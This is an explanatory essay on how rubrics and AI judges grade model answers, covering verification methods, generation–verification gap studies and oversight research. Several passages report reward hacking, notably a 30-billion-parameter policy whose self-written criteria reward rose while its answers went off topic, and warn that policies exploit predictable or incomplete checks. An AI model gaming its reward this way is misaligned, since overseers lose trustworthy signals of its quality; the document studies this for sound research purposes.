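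The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it could at best reduce the number of expert labels needed to a quarter. A correct criterion that states the fact makes judging easier in this way, as in the $7,875 example. If experts have to write or check the criterion, some of their work shifts from labeling answers to preparing the criterion, but they can reuse it for any number of answers and models.

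### Judging work that has no reference answer

For some work, nobody can put the correct answer into a criterion. Choosing which research to pursue is an example, because nobody knows the results until the research is done. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

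Even researchers with the relevant knowledge often disagreed about which proposal was better. Before the discussions, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. After the discussions, they matched 68% of the time, counting only strongly confident judgments. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work. Baig and colleagues estimate that, on the 92 selected pairs, other researchers agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

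The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the preferences, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

Expert criteria seem to help, although they can't identify which proposal is better. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' scoring guide and 60% with it. Under the guide, judges were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies that it chose correctly in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the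 same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

As in the RubricBench examples, where model-written criteria rewarded literal compliance with a request, part of the problem is what models treat as important. The researchers reduced the problem without giving the models any new knowledge about research.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposal is better. They had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results. A model that disagreed with the researchers because it had noticed a real flaw would lose points.

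## What can be checked without knowing the answer

A checking criterion is a test that may expose a wrong answer even if nobody involved knows the right one, so a judge can apply it without a reference answer. For example, a price given in kilograms is wrong whatever the correct price is. A model that can write such tests can write useful criteria for answers it could not have produced. The clearest examples come from mathematics.

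### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get one entry in the product of two matrices, you multiply a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and add up the results. Calculating every entry takes a lot of arithmetic when the matrices are large. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed product without multiplying the two matrices.

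Take two small matrices, with each row in its own brackets:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Suppose a model claims that the product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, but the judge doesn't know that. The judge picks a vector r, here a pair of zeros or ones, multiplies B by it, and then multiplies A by the result. If C is the correct product, multiplying C by r must give the same numbers. With r = (1, 1):

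Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)

A(Br) = (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93)

Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

Since 93 is not 94, C is wrong. With r = (1, 0), both routes give (19, 43) and the test misses the error, because the zero removes the second column from the calculation. Of the four possible vectors, only (1, 1) and (0, 1) reveal the error.

A random vector misses an error at most half the time, however large the matrices are. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is d × rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so the total can't be zero in both cases. As rⱼ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of a miss is at most 1/2. If the judge draws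 k vectors independently, the chance that all of them miss is at most

(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2⁻ᵏ

If a claimed matrix product is checked with 20 random vectors, a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing, and a correct product always passes. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual way of calculating the product takes a billion multiplications. Checking it with one vector takes three million, so checking it with 20 takes 60 million.

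The criterion "A(Br) equals Cr for 20 random vectors r" therefore works for any two matrices. Its writer needs to know Freivalds' theorem but not the product. The vectors must be unpredictable. If training always used (1, 1), a policy could get full marks for the wrong answer [[19, 22], [44, 49]], because its second row also adds up to 93.

### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The rules are the same for every theorem, so Lean can grade proofs that none of its programmers could have found.

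One such proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all of the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, there was no paper, only Lean code. The code has 17 million lines, which would take more than five years to read at one line every ten seconds, without sleep.

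The Lean community certified the proof within about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that people confirmed:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
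- The theorem that the code proves is the one in Mathlib. Two separate tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others, some of them in different programming languages.

Only writing the statement required anyone to understand the zeta function. A mistake there would have made the rest useless, because Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people intended. The zeta function also has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are not on the line, so a formal statement that didn't exclude them would be false. A proof of some easier statement would not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

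It is easy to leave a requirement out of a software specification. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts lists, with a formal proof that it works, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the proof would be valid. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a bad answer can meet every criterion in a rubric that leaves out a necessary one.

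Models can write specifications too, but *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to the quality of these specifications. When verification fails, it is often unclear whether the specification was wrong or the model couldn't find the proof. The problem in the sorting example is harder to notice because the verification succeeds.

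### Checks in ordinary language

Most rubrics are for prose that no program can check. A rubric writer can still include tests that don't require knowing the answer, but they are much weaker than Freivalds' check. The bicarbonate dose and the telephone lease from earlier sections show how such tests work.

A judge can check **units** without knowing any medicine. The formula for the full dose multiplies a base deficit in mEq per liter by a weight in kilograms and by 0.3 liters per kilogram. The liters and kilograms cancel, leaving mEq. An answer that omits the patient's weight gets 40 × 0.3 = 12 mEq per kilogram, which can't be a total dose. But any factor in liters per kilogram gives mEq, so 520 mEq and 780 mEq both pass. The units also don't show how much of the total to give in the first four hours.

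**Limiting cases** are situations in which the right result is obvious. A patient with no base deficit needs no bicarbonate to correct it, and by this formula a patient who is twice as heavy needs twice as much. A formula that adds a fixed 100 mEq fails both tests, but one with the wrong factor passes them. The writer has to know which limits apply. Many drugs have one standard adult dose, so the weight test would reject correct answers about those drugs.

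Internal consistency is a good test for the lease. The business pays $21,000 in total, so its expenses over the whole lease must add up to $21,000. This is true even if the business puts the lease on its balance sheet, so the test is fairer to that treatment than the criterion "gives a 2023 expense of $7,875". The question asks only about 2023, so the criterion must also require the expenses for later years. An answer that charges a full year's $10,500 to 2023, another $10,500 to 2024, and $2,625 to the last three months fails, because its total is $23,625. But the most likely mistake, recording an expense whenever the business pays, passes because $3,000 + $9,000 + $9,000 = $21,000.

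A criterion can also require **sources that support the claims**. A judge who can open the sources will catch invented references and claims that don't appear on the cited page. It's harder to catch an answer that picks a convenient source. For the bicarbonate patient, GlobalRPH supports 390 mEq while Pfizer's range ends at 325, so an answer can cite a real source for either dose. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may also take longer than writing it, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*.

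**Predictions** are most useful when someone can test them quickly, for example by running a piece of code. Wei's counterexample is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to test. A wrong answer can also make a prediction that comes true because the event would have happened anyway. For example, "The patient's pH will rise in the first four hours" would probably come true after a dose of either 150 or 390 mEq.

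Passing five of these tests gives weaker assurance than passing five of Freivalds' trials. Every wrong matrix fails for at least half of the possible vectors, so each new trial at least halves the remaining risk. With the tests here, nothing guarantees that a different one will catch an error the others missed. For example, a dose with the wrong factor passes the unit test every time, and it passes both limiting cases too.

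### General tests for written proofs

Even without a guarantee, general tests can make a weak judge much better. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge human-graded proofs of competition problems, written in ordinary prose rather than Lean code. Average accuracy, weighting correct and flawed proofs equally, ranged from about 77% for a small open model to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

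The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated a faulty step and approved it. Other times they identified a missing argument, made one up, and gave the proof credit for it.

Naik and colleagues then had an AI coding agent search for better instructions that didn't mention any particular problem. With a set of 12, GPT-OSS-120B found all but 3 of 140 errors, where an error counted as found if at least one instruction led to it. With "Proof Repair", one of the best instructions, the judge fixes the proof and rejects it if the fix is more than trivial, which makes use of the models' tendency to fill gaps.

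These instructions were too strict on their own, and some led the model to reject more than a third of correct proofs. The final version runs 12 checks, some general and some specialized, and accepts a proof if it passes at least 8. It raised the accuracy of the small Qwen3.5-35B on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the leading models in the study.

None of the instructions contained the solution to a problem. The small model seems to have had the necessary mathematics but needed instructions for using it, which is good evidence that a writer can help a judge without knowing the answer. But the search for the instructions used answers. GPT-5 Mini had marked the errors in the 140 proofs with the help of correct proofs and grading guides, and the agent used those marks to see which instructions worked.

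### How much better models check than answer

The generation–verification gap is the difference between a model's ability to produce good answers and its ability to recognize them. If models are much better at recognizing good answers than at producing them, a model may be able to grade work it couldn't do.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early study from OpenAI, also measured how well models explain the flaws they recognize. The researchers trained models to summarize part of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques. They then had a model write two summaries and chose between them using either the model's estimate of whether each had a flaw or people's ratings of how serious a flaw the model's critique of each had identified. Both methods usually did better than choosing at random, except on tasks that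 the models couldn't do at all.

For summaries, the model's own estimate worked better than its critiques, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. So the models apparently detected some flaws that they didn't put into words. A rubric writer has to put everything into words, and may lose some of its advantage in the same way. On addition and reading comprehension tasks, however, critiques worked better. All of these models were far weaker than current ones.

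Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap by letting a model filter its own answers:

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right. If the model keeps 50 of them and 30 of those are right, accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 points. Song and colleagues had models write 128 answers to each question. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen-2 on trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

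| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The gap for trivia was close to zero at every model size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model has either learned a fact or not, so asking it to check its answer adds very little.

The sudoku results are more surprising, because the rule that each row, column and block must contain every number once is about as good as a checking criterion can get. Yet only the largest model benefited from checking, and its accuracy nearly tripled. The smaller models couldn't reliably apply the rules. A short program could apply them perfectly, and there is little reason to leave a test to a model when a program can run it.

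### When models recognize facts they can't recall

Newer work suggests that a gap between recognizing and producing a correct answer can exist even for facts, though it tends to close with more training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. With too little training, the models could neither recognize nor produce the correct answer. With more, they could recognize it but not yet produce it, and with enough they could usually do both.

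Leading models show a similar pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score only half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. At those rates, if two people proposed different scores and one was right, it would accept the right one and reject the other about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88). The gap between giving the right answer and recognizing it was smaller for stock prices, which many sources repeat. Models often had trouble even recognizing old lottery numbers, which appear in few sources.

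The two studies' results may also differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. Song and colleagues had models judge their own mistakes, which the models presumably found plausible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves. A judge that resembles the policy may be closer to the models in Song and colleagues' study, since it may also find the policy's mistakes plausible.

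For a judge deciding whether a dose is "medically accurate", a hospital's local dosing custom may be more like an old lottery number than a stock price. A judge could also approve a dose from a guideline that doctors no longer use. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct.

### Checking harder work

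Reasoning is harder to check than a single fact. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and to judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had marked. A model got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if its explanation of the flaw matched the experts' analysis.

| Model | Doctoral-level problems proved | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
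|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0 | 78.1 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0 | 93.8 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8 | 94.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.2 | 95.3 | 32.0 |

GPT-OSS-120B could prove almost nothing at doctoral level. It accepted nearly all of the correct proofs, but it also accepted most of the flawed ones, so the first result is little evidence of skill at judging. On 31 doctoral-level problems used for both tasks, models that were better at writing proofs were usually better at rejecting flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between writing proofs and overall success at judging was only 0.21, partly because some strong provers were too strict. In the larger set, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, nearly all over minor issues.

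The part of judging that matters most for catching errors seems to require much of the knowledge needed to do the work, but that knowledge isn't enough. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors of its own compared with a weaker model, yet most of the flawed proofs it wrongly accepted contained such an error.

Models would do better than these figures on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that were hard to judge. Models have also improved since then, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. But Lean checked that proof, so it didn't depend on a model's ability to spot flaws in prose.

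A stronger judge doesn't always help much, either. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), using GPT-4o as the judge instead of a small model made little difference on hard problems. Checking also helped less as the models writing the answers got stronger, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Song and colleagues saw the same trend.

Combining several judges is another option. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), "gap" means the loss when a model produces a correct answer but the judge fails to pick it out. A method that combined many weak judges reduced this loss by 14.5% on average. Simply pooling their scores wasn't reliable enough because the scores were noisy and biased.

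### Whether checking is easier in general

Much research on overseeing advanced AI assumes that checking work is easier than doing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who worked on the OpenAI study of critiques, gives the example of a large codebase. People miss many bugs when they search for them unaided, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it's real.

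Computer science also lends support to the idea. Most researchers believe that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, although nobody has proved it. But this belief is about NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check, and most of the work people want from an AI may not belong to that class.

Checking an answer can be harder than producing it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it's very hard for someone who sees only the result to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes.

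A rubric writer who doesn't know the answer can still require evidence for it, as long as the task has some form of evidence that is easier to check than the answer alone. Suppose a model claims that 8,633 is the product of two primes. If the criterion requires it to list them, the judge only has to confirm that 89 and 97 are prime and that 89 × 97 = 8,633. For programs, the judge can require a proof that the program stops and reject any proof that is too hard to follow. Some good answers will fail, but the judge no longer has to handle every possible program.

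John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks people often don't know what evidence to demand. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that most things in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had known to look for them. Because buyers miss these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He sees the same problem in software, where a buyer could ask for a formal proof that a program does what it should, but specifying exactly what it should do can take as much work as writing the program.

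Commenters on Wentworth's essay point out that delegation still works well enough to sustain much of civilization. A buyer only needs a refrigerator better than one they could build in the time it takes to choose, not the best possible one. One commenter adds that researching popular products reveals clever features more often than hidden flaws.

This argument is convincing for shopping and for using a rubric to choose among a few finished answers. It is less convincing for training, because a policy can learn to exploit whatever the criteria leave out, just as Wentworth's manufacturers neglect whatever buyers don't notice.

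Leike's approach would reduce the problem by having another model look for the flaws. Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, builds on the same idea. Saunders and colleagues tested a simple version with summaries people had written to be misleading. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with a model's critiques, so they still missed it more than half the time. Confirming that a particular flaw is real is also much easier than confirming that none remain.

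According to Wei, some tasks are easier to check than to do, some are about equally hard, and some are harder to check, but preparation can change which group a task belongs to. An answer key lets anyone grade a math competition, and good test cases let a grader check code without reading it. The criterion "gives a 2023 expense of $7,875" is this kind of preparation, because someone has already worked out the number. Unit checks and consistency checks can't determine the bicarbonate dose, so a writer who doesn't know how much is safe in the first four hours has to find out.

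## Where a writer can get knowledge it lacks

A rubric writer can look for missing knowledge in experts' rubrics for similar questions, in documents, in other models' answers, and in records of which attempts succeeded. Sometimes the writer is also given a reference answer, which raised HealthBench scores by 3.5 points in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. Most questions don't come with one.

### Experts' rubrics for similar questions

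For each new health question, *RubricRAG* finds the 20 most similar HealthBench conversations and puts them in the writer's prompt, along with the rubrics physicians wrote for them. The writer was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model.

In one of the published examples, a woman in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Many of the 14 criteria in the physicians' rubric are about getting help and arranging a transfer, but some state facts about treatment. If the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby, she should raise her hips and avoid pushing the cord back in. For heavy bleeding after the birth, the advice is to massage the uterus, apply cold packs and offer salty water. An answer also loses points for suggesting maneuvers that a woman in labor can't perform on herself.

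Without examples, Qwen wrote ten general criteria, such as recommending immediate transfer and listing red flags. With examples, its twelve criteria were more practical and covered hydration, monitoring the mother and baby, and preparing for transport. But neither version mentions uterine massage or what to do about the cord. The second version also includes a criterion for a birth plan, although it is rather late to make one, and has three criteria about the need for a transfer.

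The examples also reduced a scoring error that has nothing to do with medicine. In HealthBench, a criterion with negative points describes a mistake, and an answer that makes that mistake loses those points. Five of the ten criteria that Qwen wrote without examples have negative points but describe good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency, so an answer that meets all ten gains 17 points and loses 17. With the examples, only one of the twelve criteria has this error, and an ideal answer gets 47 of 57 points.

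This was probably a common mistake. Physicians' answers averaged 0.37 on the physicians' own rubrics but −0.04 on the rubrics Qwen wrote without examples. When Qwen was given 20 random rubrics as examples, the average on its rubrics rose to 0.40.

Across 300 conversations, the share of physicians' criteria that Qwen missed fell from 56% to 41%. A criterion counts as missed if nothing in Qwen's rubric scores at least 0.2 for similarity to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is low enough that two criteria could meet it by covering the same topic, even if they have no facts in common. The correlation between scores from Qwen's rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55, but this increase had several causes.

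| Examples in the prompt | Qwen reasons before writing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.43 |
| Random rubrics | Yes | 0.47 |
| Rubrics for similar questions | Yes | 0.50 |
| Rubrics for similar questions | No | 0.55 |

About a third of the gain came from random rubrics, which contain little that is specific to a woman in labor. Turning off Qwen's reasoning accounted for even more. Choosing similar questions instead of random ones added only about 0.03, and this part of the gain is the most likely to reflect medical knowledge.

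*Rubricon* used the stronger GPT-5.1 as the writer, and adding expert rubrics from other tasks did not help. GPT-5.1 already had detailed instructions for writing criteria, so it may have had little to learn from the format of those rubrics.

Training Qwen on the physicians' rubrics apparently taught it to write more like a physician but not to choose better criteria. The score for word sequences its criteria shared with the physicians' rose from 0.19 to 0.25, but the score for similarity in meaning, as rated by a model, fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

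These tests also may not measure quality well. The correlation uses one physician's answer per question, so it doesn't show whether a rubric can rank several answers to the same question. Similar examples also helped Qwen's rubrics score physicians' answers above deliberately bad ones, but Skalnes and colleagues found that test unreliable even with the experts' own criteria.

A writer who borrows from other rubrics can copy their errors. The rubric for the woman in labor gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labor, but takes away 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Copying both criteria will confuse the judge. A fact that is correct for one patient can also be wrong for another. A dose of "about 150 mEq" is defensible for a man of 65 kg but could be dangerous in a rubric for a small child.

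### Searching before writing

A search can find facts the writer never learned, including facts that emerged after its training ended. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has a model research each question before it writes criteria. In up to ten search steps, the model collects the facts a good answer needs, the main points of disagreement, and the mistakes models tend to make. It is then told to turn its report on these findings into criteria, treating the report as ground truth.

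Mei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, using criteria from several sources. In one version, the model did the research and wrote the criteria itself. It went through three rounds of writing new criteria for the same questions and training on them. The table averages the results over three benchmarks of research and search tasks and three multiple-choice exams.

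| Source of the criteria | Research tasks | Exams |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| The datasets' own criteria | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5, after research | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini, after research | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy, round 2 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The policy, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

The policy's own criteria worked well for exams but added only one point on research tasks, where criteria written by GPT-5 and Gemini added almost three. All three models could search, so access to documents didn't make up for the policy being weaker at writing criteria. The exam gains are harder to explain, but since the training questions were not exam questions, the criteria probably taught the policy better reasoning habits rather than facts.

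None of these comparisons isolates the effect of searching, because every writer in the study did research first. The datasets' own criteria came from different people and models, so they are not a clean control. A better test would be to have GPT-5 write criteria for the same 1,000 questions from memory.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) found that criteria written after a search gave better training results than criteria written from memory. Chen and colleagues also got better revisions of medical answers with rubrics from a system that looks up sources than with rubrics from GPT-4o, but their system also divides the writing among several agents, so the search may not account for all of the improvement.

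Mei and colleagues also made searching easier by using a stored collection of relevant documents instead of the live web. When a model trained on the third-round criteria answered questions using live search, its score fell from 72.6 to 65.8 on one research benchmark and from 39.9 to 31.7 on another. A rubric writer would probably find less on the live web too.

### Errors that come with a search

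In one of Mei and colleagues' training questions, a neurologist asks for advice on direct oral anticoagulants, a newer group of blood thinners, according to the "updated 2022" American stroke guidelines. The patient is 72, has an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) and has had a small stroke.

In the first round, the policy's main criterion rewarded answers that recommended overlapping treatment with warfarin, an older blood thinner, and one of the newer drugs. Standard practice is to switch directly from one to the other, so a judge who followed the criterion would have rewarded dangerous advice. The criterion also cited "the 2022 guidelines", repeating the neurologist's date, although the usual stroke guideline is from 2021.

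The error was gone in the second round. The new criteria give the standard dose of apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, and the conditions for halving it. The third-round criteria add how long to stop the drugs before a procedure. Mei and colleagues present this as self-correction, but it may just reflect a fresh attempt. First- and second-round rubrics for the same question shared only about 13% of their vocabulary, so the policy was mostly starting over. Because a new draft can also introduce new errors, showing that the policy was correcting itself would require counting the false criteria in each round across many questions.

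The later rubrics look more expert. The share containing a numerical threshold rose from 4% in the first round to 42% in the second, compared with only 2% of the datasets' own rubrics. Mei and colleagues call this measure "verifiability", but they compute it by searching the text for a comparison sign followed by a number. A false threshold therefore counts as much as a true one, and a writer can score very high without knowing the subject.

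Documents didn't prevent reward hacking either. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, averaged about 51 on research tasks after each of the first three rounds, then fell to 22.7 in the fourth. Between the third and fourth rounds, the average reward from its own criteria rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The fourth-round model wrote fluent answers that were often off topic.

DR Tulu partly addresses this problem. GPT-4.1 writes the first criteria after a web search, then adds more during training based on the policy's latest answers and the pages the policy found. The added criteria can reward useful information that the first search missed and penalize new bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 52.8 during this training. However, the added criteria are less independent of the policy, so if the policy finds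 a page with a wrong dose and GPT-4.1 does not catch the error, the wrong dose can become a requirement.

### Starting from a text

A developer can also start with a document and choose a question that it answers. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, do this with a single model, Qwen-2.5-7B, in every role. For health questions, the process has four steps:

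1. The model reads up to 1,024 words of a medical article and writes a question that the text can answer, along with a reference answer.
2. It answers the question 32 times without seeing the text.
3. It looks at the text again and writes up to five criteria, copying the correct answer from the text into a criterion where there is one.
4. It grades its answers, then trains on the best and worst to make answers like the best more likely.

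This gives the grader an advantage over the policy, even though they are the same model, because only the grader has criteria based on the text. In effect, deferring criteria become fact-stating ones.

The measured benefit of using the article is small. Training raised the model's score on 500 HealthBench conversations from 26.7 to 29.6. The score was still about 29 when the model wrote its criteria and graded without the article. That difference is no larger than the standard error of 0.75, so most of the gain did not come from the article. A quarter of the criteria were about relevance and another 18% about clarity, so many of them needed no facts from it.

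Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to check how often the answer chosen as best was better than the one chosen as worst. It was better in 85% of pairs with the text and 82% without it, according to a rubric that GPT-4o-mini wrote and applied. If GPT-4o-mini lacks knowledge of a fact in the article, it could mark a correct choice as a mistake.

The method also relies on the article being right. Published sources give different bicarbonate doses, so the "correct" answer would depend on which one the model read. The method can't help with someone else's question unless a suitable document is available.

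### Comparing better and worse answers

Some methods give the writer answers instead of documents. *Rubricon* uses five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. A judge checks every criterion against all eight, and the program calculates its "edge":

edge = share of the stronger model's answers that meet it − share of the weaker model's answers that meet it

GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and the program keeps the one with the highest average edge. Later it removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, meaning the weaker model's answers meet it noticeably more often than the stronger model's. This assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, which is usually true but doesn't explain why they are better.

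Suppose the stronger model always recommends 390 mEq for the bicarbonate patient, and one of the weaker model's three answers happens to recommend 150. The edges might look like this:

| Criterion | Stronger model | Weaker model | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a section on monitoring | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Gives less than the full deficit in the first four hours | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |

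The form criterion does best, and the program deletes the criterion that states the reference dose. An edge can support facts that the stronger model gets right, but it works against facts that the model gets wrong. This limited the main experiments because GPT-5.1 was both the stronger model and the writer. Its answers could include something missing from its criteria, but they were unlikely to contain much knowledge it lacked.

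One could test whether the edge selects for correctness or style by rewriting the weaker model's answers in the stronger model's style without changing their content. Only criteria about content would then keep their edge. The published results give only indirect evidence. The share of criteria about reasoning grew by 33 to 45% during refinement, which suggests that the process does more than collect stylistic habits. The finished rubrics also agreed better with expert rubrics when scoring answers from eight other models, including Claude and Gemini models, so they didn't just favor the style of GPT-5.1.

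But the edge seems to have contributed little to this agreement. Across four benchmarks, the average rank correlation with expert rubrics was 0.359 for a typical draft and 0.364 for the draft with the highest average edge. The largest single improvement in the first round, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from adding criteria for defects the rubric had missed. To find them, GPT-5.1 wrote deliberately bad answers that the rubric might fail to catch, and a reviewer that hadn't seen the rubric listed their defects. Removing misleading criteria at the end of the round raised the correlation from 0.395 to 0.408, and a second round raised it to 0.428. The best competing method, by Shen and colleagues, reached 0.393.

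So a model can have the knowledge to identify what is wrong with an answer and still not write a criterion against it in advance. Most of Rubricon's improvement seems to come from giving the writer more chances to use knowledge it already has. Some knowledge came from outside, since two of the four benchmarks supplied experts' reasoning or example answers with the tasks. But the correlation also rose in the other two, from 0.35 to 0.42 on 28 professional tasks and from 0.35 to 0.39 on 80 consumer tasks.

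Example answers can't show everything a rubric needs to cover. In one case, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. Rubricon removed the criterion against reassuring the user that the situation can be managed at home, because even an evasive answer would pass it. The finished rubric still ranked the eight models' answers much as the physicians' rubric did, with a correlation of 0.93. Removing the criterion makes sense for evaluating current models, which rarely give such reassurance. In training, though, a policy can develop new faults, and a criterion that every current answer passes might prevent a future mistake.

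People also discover their criteria by reading answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners as they graded model outputs and worked out criteria for them. The participants needed criteria to grade, but they revised them as they went, adding requirements when they saw new kinds of failure and reinterpreting existing requirements. The researchers call this "criteria drift". The participants probably didn't learn much about the subject, but reading the outputs made them notice what they cared about. The people who wrote RubricBench's human rubrics never saw the answers, so they may have left out requirements they would have added after reading a few.

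Comparing answers with an expert's reference can cause the opposite problem. Rubricon's developers tried having a model list how answers differed from the reference and turn those differences into criteria, but the criteria required the expert's particular choices and penalized valid alternatives. Requiring "about 150 mEq" could be an example, since other published doses are also defensible.

### Learning from what worked

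The strongest evidence that a writer can go beyond its initial knowledge comes from *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026). Lyu, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to craft items in a game by looking up recipes. The model can hand part of a job, such as making the planks for a table, to a copy of itself. It writes weighted criteria for that part before the copy starts, then uses them to score the copy's work. The score becomes the copy's reward.

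The researchers also trained the model to write better criteria. They saved the state of the game when the model handed over a job, ran the same job several times, and had a program check which attempts succeeded. Every pair of a successful and a failed attempt then gave a penalty:

penalty = max(0, margin − score of the success + score of the failure)

Suppose the margin is 0.2. If a successful attempt scores 0.7 under the criteria and a failed one scores 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. If the successful attempt scores 0.9 instead, the penalty is zero. The model therefore learns to write criteria that score successes clearly above failures. To learn this, it needs a record of which attempts worked, but not criteria written by an expert.

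The table shows how often the agents completed their tasks after training with different criteria. Kimi is a much larger, leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one general rubric for all jobs | Small model | 67.8% |
| Small model, not trained to write criteria | Small model | 72.3% |
| Kimi | Small model | 71.4% |
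| Kimi | Kimi | 73.1% |
| Small model, trained on successes and failures | Small model | 74.8% |
| Same, but also rewarded for spreading scores apart | Small model | 65.8% |

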